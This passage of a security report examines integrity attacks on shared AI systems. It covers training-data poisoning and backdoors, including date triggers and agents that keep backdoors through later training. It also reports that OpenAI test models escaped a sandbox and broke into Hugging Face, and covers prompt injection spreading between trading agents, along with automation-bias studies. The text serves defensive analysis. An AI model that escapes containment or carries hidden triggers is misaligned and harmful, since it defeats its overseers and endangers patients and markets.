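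### Poisoned training data

An attacker may be able to change a model without breaking into the vendor's computers by planting documents in its training data, which is called *data poisoning*. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. The effect reaches every customer who uses the finished model, and reinstalling the software doesn't remove it.

Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, which is wrong behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Otherwise the model works as well as an unpoisoned one, so ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss the backdoor. Suppose a triage model has a backdoor triggered by the name of a rare drug that 1 patient in 1,000 takes. If a hospital tests the model on 5,000 past cases, about five will mention the drug. Getting all five wrong would lower the model's accuracy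 from 95% to 94.9%, while chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.3 percentage points. If the trigger is a random string of characters that no real record contains, the test can't reveal the backdoor.

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published an experiment on how many malicious documents an attacker needs to poison a model. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. For the largest model in this experiment, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents of the size the researchers used.

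Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents taught the models to write normally until they met the trigger and then produce gibberish, a deliberately harmless behaviour.

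One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers measured the effect by how unpredictable the text became after the trigger. A rise of 50 means visibly damaged text, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200.

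In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the backdoor's success. So if a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, adding more clean records might not offset the poisoned ones.

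The study is strong evidence that more clean data does not dilute a planted association, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could plant subtle errors in a deployed medical or financial system. This backdoor produces gibberish, which is easy to recognise, and the researchers describe it as a denial-of-service attack, or an attack on availability in this report's terms. A false triage rating is useful to an attacker only if it looks plausible and depends on the patient's condition. Souly and colleagues leave open whether teaching a model such behaviour takes more documents.

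They also tested these models before *post-training*, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful and safe assistant. Post-training might remove a backdoor. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they kept training the model on clean text. The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

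Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that came closer to a subtle error. In 2023 Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. If the chosen phrase were a company's name, software that reads the news for investors might rate article after article about that company as negative, and each rating would look like an ordinary opinion. But Wan and colleagues poisoned a later stage of training in an older kind of model, so their result does not show that the same number would work in the web data used to train a current one.

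A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), addresses the question about post-training. The researchers trained three models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoors survived this later training, which used only clean data and included worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for completing tasks. This makes the threat more realistic, particularly because a backdoored agent can run a harmful command, not just write a bad sentence. Still, all three models are smaller than the largest one in the 2025 study and far smaller than today's leading models.

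A backdoor changes no decisions until its trigger appears, even if it is in every copy of a model. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the attacker has to get that phrase in front of each copy, so the backdoor reaches no further than an altered input or a shared document would. If the trigger occurs naturally, like the drug name, the backdoor can affect many users with no further effort, but ordinary use also gives the vendor more chances to discover it. An attacker who wants a large, simultaneous effect might choose a date as the trigger. The backdoor would stay hidden in tests run before that date, then affect every system that reads the date.

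### The model's weights

Direct access to the weights gives an attacker the most control. They can adjust and test a copy of the model until it behaves as they want, then replace the original with it. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the replacement can affect every customer at once. If customers run the model themselves, it affects those who download the altered file.

Customers can detect a swapped file by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the one the vendor publishes. Changing even one weight changes the code. The check fails if the intruder can also replace the published fingerprint. It also can't detect poisoned training data, because the vendor computes the published fingerprint from the model that was trained on that data.

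Many developers download models from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets, so an intruder there might reach a great many users. In 2026, AI models broke into the company's production systems during a test by OpenAI. According to Lorica, OpenAI was running models built for cybersecurity work, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. The models escaped to the open internet, reportedly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and apparently nobody noticed for days.

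OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters for the exercise, and the network isolation was weaker than the test assumed. Lorica thinks calling the models "rogue" explains little, since people made both decisions. For Hugging Face, the incident was a compromise by an outsider, whatever the models were trying to achieve.

Lorica's account mentions no altered models or datasets, and no wrong outputs at the organisations that use them. The intrusion is evidence that an outsider can get into a supplier that many AI developers share and go unnoticed for days, but not that anyone's decisions changed as a result.

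### Wrong answers compared with outages

An outage is obvious at once, and most of the disruption ends when the system returns. After an integrity attack, a hospital has to discover that something is wrong and then work out which past ratings to distrust. If the altered triage model runs for a week in forty departments, investigators have to find 560 wrong ratings among 56,000, and some of the patients who were wrongly rated will have gone home.

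The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, and the European Central Bank have both warned about dependence on a few AI suppliers. Yao and colleagues argue that existing analyses of this dependence deal almost entirely with disrupted service and the difficulty of changing vendors, and neglect the possibility that a supplier's outputs are wrong. A bank that plans only for disruptions may have a backup supplier, but it will have no reason to switch while the main one appears to be working.

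They also criticize the rules for using AI in finance, arguing that the EU's AI Act, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on models and Singapore's principles for financial firms all rely on manipulation leaving detectable traces in a system's outputs. This is less convincing as a general claim, because by their own description the Federal Reserve's guidance also requires independent validation of models, although a validation completed before an attack would not detect later tampering. They concede that large enough manipulation would distort market prices, which investigators could observe without examining the AI system.

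The supervisors understandably emphasize outages, because they have many real ones to study. Known integrity attacks on shared AI systems are much rarer, but a successful one may never become known, so counting known cases probably understates the risk of these attacks relative to outages.

How long wrong answers go unnoticed depends partly on who is tracking them, because a single department may see too few to notice. Suppose the triage model normally rates 30% of patients as low-urgency, and the tampering wrongly adds the one patient in a hundred with the chest-pain pattern. A department that sees 200 patients a day would then have about 62 low-urgency patients instead of 60. That number typically varies by six or seven by chance, so two more would not stand out.

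The excess grows in proportion to the number of days, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the excess eventually stands out. A single department needs about six weeks before the excess reaches twice the typical random variation, a common threshold for taking a closer look. The forty departments together reach it in about a day. Both times would be longer in practice, because a flu outbreak or a holiday weekend also changes the mix of patients. Reaching the threshold in a day also requires somebody to collect the ratings from all forty departments and compare them with the model's earlier ratings.

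## When a wrong output becomes a harmful action

A tampered triage model takes a day or more to notice, and patients keep arriving in the meantime. How many of them are harmed depends on how the model's rating determines their place in the queue. The rating is *advice* if the nurse reads it and then decides where the patient goes. It is a *default* if the software places the patient and the nurse can move them. Under *automatic execution*, the software places the patient and nobody checks.

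The difference between advice and a default matters most when staff are busy. A nurse with no time to consider advice still has to make a decision, and may make a good one. A default takes effect unless someone changes it, so a nurse with no time to look at it accepts it.

People who have to approve an AI system's actions can also start approving them almost automatically. Claude Code, a coding assistant, can ask for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But a user who has just approved thirty requests may not read the next one closely.

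### Counting the harmful actions

A rough count of the damage from an integrity attack needs only four numbers:

harmful actions = decisions per hour × share altered × share that passes review × hours until detection

Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform supports 2,000 decisions an hour and reviewers let through 80% of altered outputs. An attacker who alters every output causes 1,600 harmful actions an hour, but someone is likely to notice quickly. If that takes half an hour, the total is 800. An attacker who alters only 5% of outputs causes 80 harmful actions an hour. If nobody notices for 72 hours, the total is 5,760, about seven times as many.

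The subtle attack does more harm here because it alters outputs at a twentieth of the rate but lasts 144 times as long. Whether real attacks follow this pattern depends on how people discover them. Suppose every harmful action has the same small chance of exposing the attack, for example because a patient complains. An attack at a twentieth of the rate would then last about twenty times as long, or ten hours, and the total would again be 800, so the attacker would gain nothing by altering fewer outputs at a time.

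Restraint helps the attacker if the defender relies on statistics, such as an excess of low-urgency ratings. Nagaraj and Lee apply a standard result about monitoring, in which the detection delay has two parts. The first is the wait for the next check. The second is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the change being detected, so it is 400 times as long for a change one-twentieth the size. Ignoring the wait, the subtle attack would last 200 hours and cause 16,000 harmful actions. The 72 hours in the example lies between these two cases.

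An attacker may still prefer the obvious attack. Eight hundred wrong decisions in half an hour could overwhelm a hospital group that would cope with 80 an hour, and an attacker who wants chaos on a particular day needs a fast attack. The count also gives equal weight to all harmful actions and assumes that a fixed share passes review, although that share varies enormously in experiments.

### Whether people catch wrong advice

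*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The experiments most relevant to an attack are those in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong advice, because an attacker can choose any case, while a model's natural mistakes often fall on cases that people also find hard.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the ordinary advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, and the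 gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The gap between the two groups' scores probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the scores cover all six cases and only three were altered. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 28 points.

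An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes, more closely resembles an attacker taking over a trusted system. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

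The illustration's figure of 80% passing review is close to the rate that *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found among members of the public. In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set to give at random either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. When it was wrong, people who consulted it followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

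These puzzles were designed to mislead, and little depended on the answers. Trained staff working on familiar material can do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance for pathologists. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The errors were not planted, but the result shows that review can stop most of them.

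One likely reason for the difference is that the pathologists could examine the tissue themselves. Reviewers with less evidence to check a recommendation against may rely on it more. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who judged images and relied little on the AI. The triage nurses in the forty hospitals are probably somewhere between these groups, since they can see the patient but have little time and no test results.

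The way an AI system presents a wrong diagnosis also affects how often doctors follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis followed it in 25% to 31% of the cases where it was wrong, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in about 30%. Between 63% and 80% of those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses adopted a wrong first choice. The vendor normally chooses the format, so an intruder who controls the vendor's updates could change it along with the diagnosis.

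Evidence that seems to support a wrong answer can be particularly harmful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. Still, the pattern is directly relevant to the false regional guideline, because a doctor who checks the altered advice against the altered guideline will find that they agree.

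### What improves review

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

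The trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light produced the effect. The traffic light should help against an intruder who has compromised only one vendor, because the other models' ratings would be unaffected. It would help less if all the models used the same false guideline or tended to make the same mistake.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants received a small payment for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. At the higher rate, the subtle attack in the illustration would cause about 4,150 harmful actions instead of 5,760. Few real jobs provide such feedback, and an integrity attack works best where mistakes take a long time to show. A nurse, for example, may never learn what happened to a patient who left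 after a long wait.

People may also be less likely to follow wrong advice if they make their own judgement before seeing it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found this in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered before seeing the advice, and most still gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

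Good review also shortens detection time if someone counts the rejections. In the subtle attack, reviewers who let through 80% of the altered outputs still reject 20 an hour. A vendor that received all of those rejections might notice the increase well before 72 hours. If hospitals don't share their rejections, the reviewers still protect some patients but give little warning to anyone else.

None of this helps when the attack stops the system from raising an alert. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accepting a wrong suggestion and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If an attacker suppresses an alert about a dangerous drug combination, the pharmacist has no recommendation to question. Experiments that provide advice in every case give little evidence of how often people would catch such an omission.

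### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure does not clearly make people defer to AI more often. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Half of the images had a time limit. Wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%, and the time limit didn't increase that rate. But it made the resulting estimates less accurate, because the experts moved further towards the AI's number.

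Shaw and Nave found something similar when they gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit, which is not a reliable difference. But the time limit reduced the accuracy of people working without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. A hurried reviewer may reject a bad recommendation as often as before and still replace it with another wrong answer.

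People seem to review actions less reliably after a long run of requests. Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people reviewing commands in Claude Code caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall during the session, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the comparison to justify letting the classifier replace manual approval by default. Even so, a drop that large suggests that a person who approves actions all day provides much less protection than they would in a short experiment.

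If each review takes a minute, reviewing 2,000 decisions an hour requires 34 people working without a break. An organisation that bought an AI system to save labour is unlikely to hire that many. Twelve people could do it if each review took 20 seconds, which is about how long reviews of military target lists took, according to journalists.

### What can be undone

The count so far doesn't separate actions that can be reversed from those that can't, such as a missile strike on the wrong building. A bank can ask for the return of a wrong payment and may get it back if the recipient hasn't moved the money. A hospital can repeat a misread scan, but the patient needs another appointment, and a tumour may have grown in the meantime.

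Whether a harmful action can be reversed also depends on how soon people detect the mistake. A payment that the bank could have recovered on Monday may be unrecoverable by Thursday. Because a subtle attack takes longer to detect, it causes more harmful actions and leaves less time to reverse them.

Nagaraj and Lee give a mathematical argument that detection cannot replace prevention when an action is irreversible. In their model, an operator can spend money on reviewing actions, on making them reversible, or on prevention, which means making some of the dangerous actions impossible. Their Theorem 1.6 concerns an operator who spends nothing on prevention. However much that operator spends on review and reversal, the expected shortfall (the average loss over the worst outcomes) is at least

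θ × min{1, p\*/(1−τ)}

Here θ is the smallest loss that an irreversible catastrophe can cause, p\* is its probability in the worst attack scenario considered, and τ again sets how many outcomes count as the worst. In the paper's invented example, θ is $50,000, p\* is about 0.0059 and τ is 0.99. The minimum is nearly $30,000, but the operator will accept only $2,500. The simulated figure is about $148,000 because most catastrophes cost much more than $50,000.

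Nagaraj and Lee prove that unlimited spending on review and reversal can reduce recoverable losses to zero but does not reduce irreversible losses. The result depends on their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This assumption fits an agent that can send an unrecoverable payment in milliseconds, but not a weapon that fires only after an officer has examined the target and agreed.

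Nagaraj and Lee concede that if review blocks the action with probability q, the minimum shrinks to 1−q times its former size, and review can partly replace prevention. They describe the result as a claim about how a particular system is built, not a universal law, and say the system's designers must defend it case by case.

The concession matters less if reviewers are poor. In the example, review would have to stop about 98% of the catastrophic actions to reduce $148,000 to $2,500. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 20% of wrong answers, and the pathologists in the lung study avoided harm in only about 90% of the readings where the model was wrong. The dollar figures are invented, so 98% is not a standard for real systems, but the calculation shows that review that works well for ordinary errors may be far too weak for a rare disaster.

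Their Corollary 4.13 makes a related claim about monitoring over time. Suppose an irreversible event occurs at an average rate Λ and takes no time to complete. The probability that it happens at least once during a period T is

1 − exp(−ΛT)

If events happen on average once in ten years, the probability of at least one in any given year is about 9.5%. Adding monitors or checking more often doesn't change this, because a monitor detects an event only after it has happened. The only way to lower the probability is to lower the event rate, Λ, for example by removing the agent's permission to make large payments.

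This result also assumes that monitoring and intervention affect neither the rate of catastrophes nor the hidden condition that may raise it, such as an intruder's control of the agent. Many attacks don't fit these assumptions, because the intruder needs time to prepare. At Binance, the attackers took over two developers' systems nine days before they stole anything. The transfers may have been irreversible, but discovering the intrusion during those nine days could have prevented them. Detection can also prevent further wrong strikes after the first, even though it can't undo that one. The corollary only covers whether a first one happens.

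### Why a delay changes the answer

Nagaraj and Lee's result on monitoring no longer holds if an action becomes final only some time after it starts. For example, a bank might hold large transfers for a day, or a system might require a second confirmation. If the delay is longer than the time needed to detect the problem and react, the action is effectively reversible.

The two attacks in the illustration show how long the delay has to be. The table gives the number of harmful actions that become final if staff cancel all pending actions as soon as they discover the attack.

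| Delay before an action becomes final | All outputs altered, found after half an hour | 5% altered, found after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 5,760 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 5,680 |
| 24 hours | 0 | 3,840 |
| 72 hours | 0 | 0 |

An hour's delay completely stops the obvious attack but barely affects the subtle one. Nagaraj and Lee classify an enforced delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. That is reasonable, but a delay without detection only postpones the harm.

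The thefts at Binance went on for nearly four hours. A one-day hold on large withdrawals would probably have saved most of the money, but only if the stolen credentials could not switch it off.

Delays have drawbacks and are sometimes impossible. A house buyer may accept a day's wait for a large payment, but a patient having a heart attack can't wait while someone checks whether the triage model is sound.

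## Trading, credit and payments

Financial firms often act on a computer's output within seconds, and many rely on the same news feeds, data and software vendors. They also record every trade, so investigators can later work out what happened and when. This makes finance a good place to test whether one compromised AI system can cause cascading harm, although much of the evidence about AI comes from simulations.

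### Where AI makes financial decisions

Some brokers now let AI agents trade for ordinary customers. The agent is typically a language model that reads prices and news and decides what to buy or sell. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 accounts with such agents at the American broker Robinhood by September 2026.

Banks use AI for fraud screening, lending and sorting money-laundering alerts, according to Leytes (2026) in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, which argues that they depend on a small set of vendors for all three. Payment operators are also building AI into fraud detection, according to OMFIF's *AI and the future of payment system oversight* (2026).

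The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024. Three-quarters already used AI, and outside suppliers provided about a third of the applications. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named. Just over half the applications made some decisions automatically, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates the agents that brokers now offer, so it probably understates how much AI does without a person today.

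Concentration is greater further down the supply chain, in cloud computing and chips. Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) quotes market-research estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell about 64% of the world's cloud computing, and that Nvidia makes about 92% of the graphics chips in data centres. These figures cover all industries, so they suggest that banks are likely to share suppliers but don't measure how many do.

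### Trading agents and a false headline

Wang and Saxena first rated 15 published designs for trading agents on nine measures, five about security and four about market stress. The stress measures were whether the design could foresee a crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover. No design earned full credit on any stress measure, and 39 of the 60 stress ratings gave no credit. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond, and none required both a record of where a news item came from and confirmation from a second source.

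The designs also had a lot in common. Fourteen of the 15 read news, and 12 used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family.

A paper may leave out a control that the software has, so Wang and Saxena also audited the seven designs whose code was public. None enforced a loss limit or a maximum position outside the model. QuantAgent's code lacked the risk-management agent that its paper described. Two designs ran code written by the model directly on the operator's computer, so an attacker might take over the machine by hiding instructions in a news item.

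But none of the seven releases could send an order to a broker. They are research prototypes, and anyone who uses one for trading has to add that connection and could add limits at the same time. The audit is good evidence that people who copy these designs start without protection, but weaker evidence about commercial products, whose code Wang and Saxena could not inspect.

The next experiment tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade shares. Each model managed 300 shares in a company across 108 market situations and answered three times for each situation. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw this report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

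Selling can be reasonable for one investor, since accounting investigations often end badly. The danger comes from many agents selling at the same time.

The models also received four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 about Emulex, a maker of networking equipment. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about a false Associated Press tweet from 2013 about explosions at the White House and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually on the grounds that the news needed confirmation.

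Gemini's results show why famous hoaxes make a poor test. When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions and often identified the tweet as a hoax. When Wang and Saxena changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recognized the original incident, which would not help it with a new hoax.

An attacker can also cause a loss without changing the agent's view of the market. Robinhood announced in July 2026 that agents could trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that expects a $100 stock to hold its value. The agent sells a contract that lets the buyer sell it 100 shares at $100 each, and limits its risk by buying a second contract that lets it sell 100 shares at $95 each. It can then lose at most $400. If an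 attacker persuades the agent to skip the second contract, it can lose $9,900 with the same forecast. Someone who checks only whether the agent expects the price to rise or fall would miss the added risk. Wang and Saxena did not attack an options agent, so their argument rests on how the contracts work.

### What hundreds of agents do to a price

To find out when individual sales add up to a crash, Wang and Saxena simulated one hour of trading in a single stock worth $100. Each second, the price changes by

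λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ is the effect of one share on the price. It starts at $0.0004 and rises up to fivefold when the price becomes volatile, because real markets also have fewer willing buyers and sellers at such times. Against the agents stand value traders, who know what the stock is worth. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100.

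Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second. The value traders buy shares at that rate once the price is $2.50 below its true value, so by a rough calculation the price should settle there. In the simulation, it falls by 2.6%. The fall depends on how fast the shares are sold as well as how many.

The agents sell faster. Each holds 300 shares and decides every four minutes, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular free design, takes. If 400 agents trade and 14 in 15 see the false headline, they sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. By the same calculation, the price should fall by nearly $6. But the simulated price falls by 9.6% on average, probably because the agents sell in blocks of 300 that sometimes arrive close together. When Wang and Saxena had each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash.

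A flash crash here means a fall of at least 5%. With agents that decide as DeepSeek does, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever of the three models was used. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners had already sold. With 400 agents, the owners lost 5.2% of the value of their holdings to whoever bought the shares cheaply. An attacker could profit by betting on a fall before publishing the headline.

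US exchanges have an automatic pause, called Limit Up-Limit Down, for this kind of event. For large stocks, it keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the false headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average and the band fell along with the price.

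Wang and Saxena also tested a moderate sale with no attacker and a crash as large as the one in US markets in 2010. The table gives the average maximum price fall, in per cent, with 400 agents that decide as DeepSeek does.

| Protection | False headline | Moderate sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no protection | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
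| Automatic halt | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second source for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Halt and limits together | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without consulting the model. The limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Together, these hard limits prevent the agents from causing a crash or making one worse. Requiring a second source works best against a false headline but does nothing when the agents are reacting to the price.

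A stop-loss order, a common type of limit, sells shares once the price has fallen by a set amount. With a 3% stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of forced sales triggered the next. A limit that makes the agent stop trading does not have this effect.

The halt sometimes freezes trading unnecessarily. In calm markets, this happened 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour with Gemini agents, which trade more. Deployers can reduce these false alarms by requiring a sharper fall to trigger the halt, but this slightly weakens protection.

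### How realistic the simulated market is

The simulation's weakest assumption is that so many agents hold the same stock and decide at the same pace. When Wang and Saxena had each agent decide at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still crashed it in 97%. Dividing the agents among five investing styles reduced the share of runs that crashed from about 92% to 4% with 200 agents, but with 400 agents every run still crashed.

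Mixing the three models made almost no difference to the crash triggered by the headline, because all three sell in response to it. Here, using several vendors does little to protect against a common shock.

The stock is also thinly traded. Selling $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which would not normally happen to a company like Microsoft. But a larger group of 3,000 agents crashed a market ten times as deep in at least 96% of runs. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times as deep, would be about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But each would need to hold $30,000 of the same stock, which is a lot for a small investor, and they would all have to react to the same headline.

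The simulation is too fragile in some respects, because nobody in it calls the company to check the story and the exchange can't suspend trading while the company issues a denial. It is also too stable in others, because the value traders always know the right price and never run out of money or lose their nerve. When Wang and Saxena halved the number of value traders, the 2010-sized crash deepened from 9.2% to 18.4% before any agents joined in.

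At most, the simulation suggests that a few thousand similar agents could briefly crash a thinly traded stock. It doesn't show that they could crash the whole stock market. It also doesn't test what an intruder who controls the agents themselves could do, because the simulated attacker only plants a headline. Wang and Saxena found no study that measures how far compromised agents can move a market where other AI agents trade.

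Compromise could also spread between agents that read one another's messages. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write plausible but misleading social-media posts, then tracked their influence through teams of trading agents, from the analyst that read them to the coordinator that made the decision. Some team arrangements weakened the effect. In one test of three leading models, the lowest rate of obeying hidden instructions was 10.7%. Wang and Saxena calculate that even an agent with that rate could start an outbreak if ten others read each message. Each compromised agent would then compromise 1.07 more on average, just above the threshold of one for uncontrolled spread. They assume that every agent that obeys also passes the instruction on, so the obedience rate needed for an outbreak is probably higher than they calculate.

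### Four shocks in real markets

Automated trading is older than language models. Four incidents show what happens when many traders, or one very fast trader, react to something false or faulty.

| Incident | Was it an attack? | Loss and speed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex hoax, August 2000 | Yes, a fake press release | $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes | The exchange halted trading, and the price regained most of the loss that day |
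| Flash Crash, May 2010 | Mainly not, though fake orders may have contributed | Nearly $1 trillion of market value within minutes | Most of the fall reversed within the hour |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | No, a software fault | More than $460 million in 45 minutes | The firm needed a rescue and merged with a rival in 2013 |
| Associated Press tweet, April 2013 | Yes, a hijacked account | $136 billion of market value in minutes | Prices recovered within minutes |

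The sums are not directly comparable. Knight's $460 million was a real loss to one firm, while the $136 billion was a fall in market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Most of that was a paper loss that disappeared when the price recovered. Only people who sold while the price was down lost money, and the buyers gained what they lost.

Mark Jakob, the Emulex hoaxer, had bet that the shares would fall. He distributed the false story through a press-release service where he used to work, and did not need to break into any trading system. The hoax resembles the false guideline in the triage example, where an attacker changes something that many users read.

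The false tweet is an even closer comparison because the intruders took over a trusted source. Wang and Saxena attribute the speed of the fall to automated systems that traded on the headline before anyone checked it. This is good evidence that one compromised source can change many financial decisions within minutes, though the recovery is equally good evidence that the damage can be brief when the lie is easy to disprove.

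In the Flash Crash, high-speed traders bought stock-market futures from a large automated sale and passed the contracts rapidly among themselves. US authorities later said that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, but economists disagree about how much it contributed to the crash. The crash is evidence of a cascade because investors who had no part in the original sale received absurd prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

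Knight's failure shows what can happen without a hard limit on orders. The company was trying to fill 212 customer orders when code unused for years became active again on one server and sent more than 4 million orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight's controls did not stop them before they reached the market. An intruder who controlled the same server could have done similar damage, and probably more by choosing when to send the orders.

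None of the four involved a compromised AI system. Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* describes a possible example from March 2025, when several Western financial institutions noticed unusual trades that suggested someone had poisoned their models' data. It says the details are confidential. Without the names of the institutions, the size of the losses or the evidence of tampering, the account justifies little more than an investigation.

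### A compromised vendor and its banks

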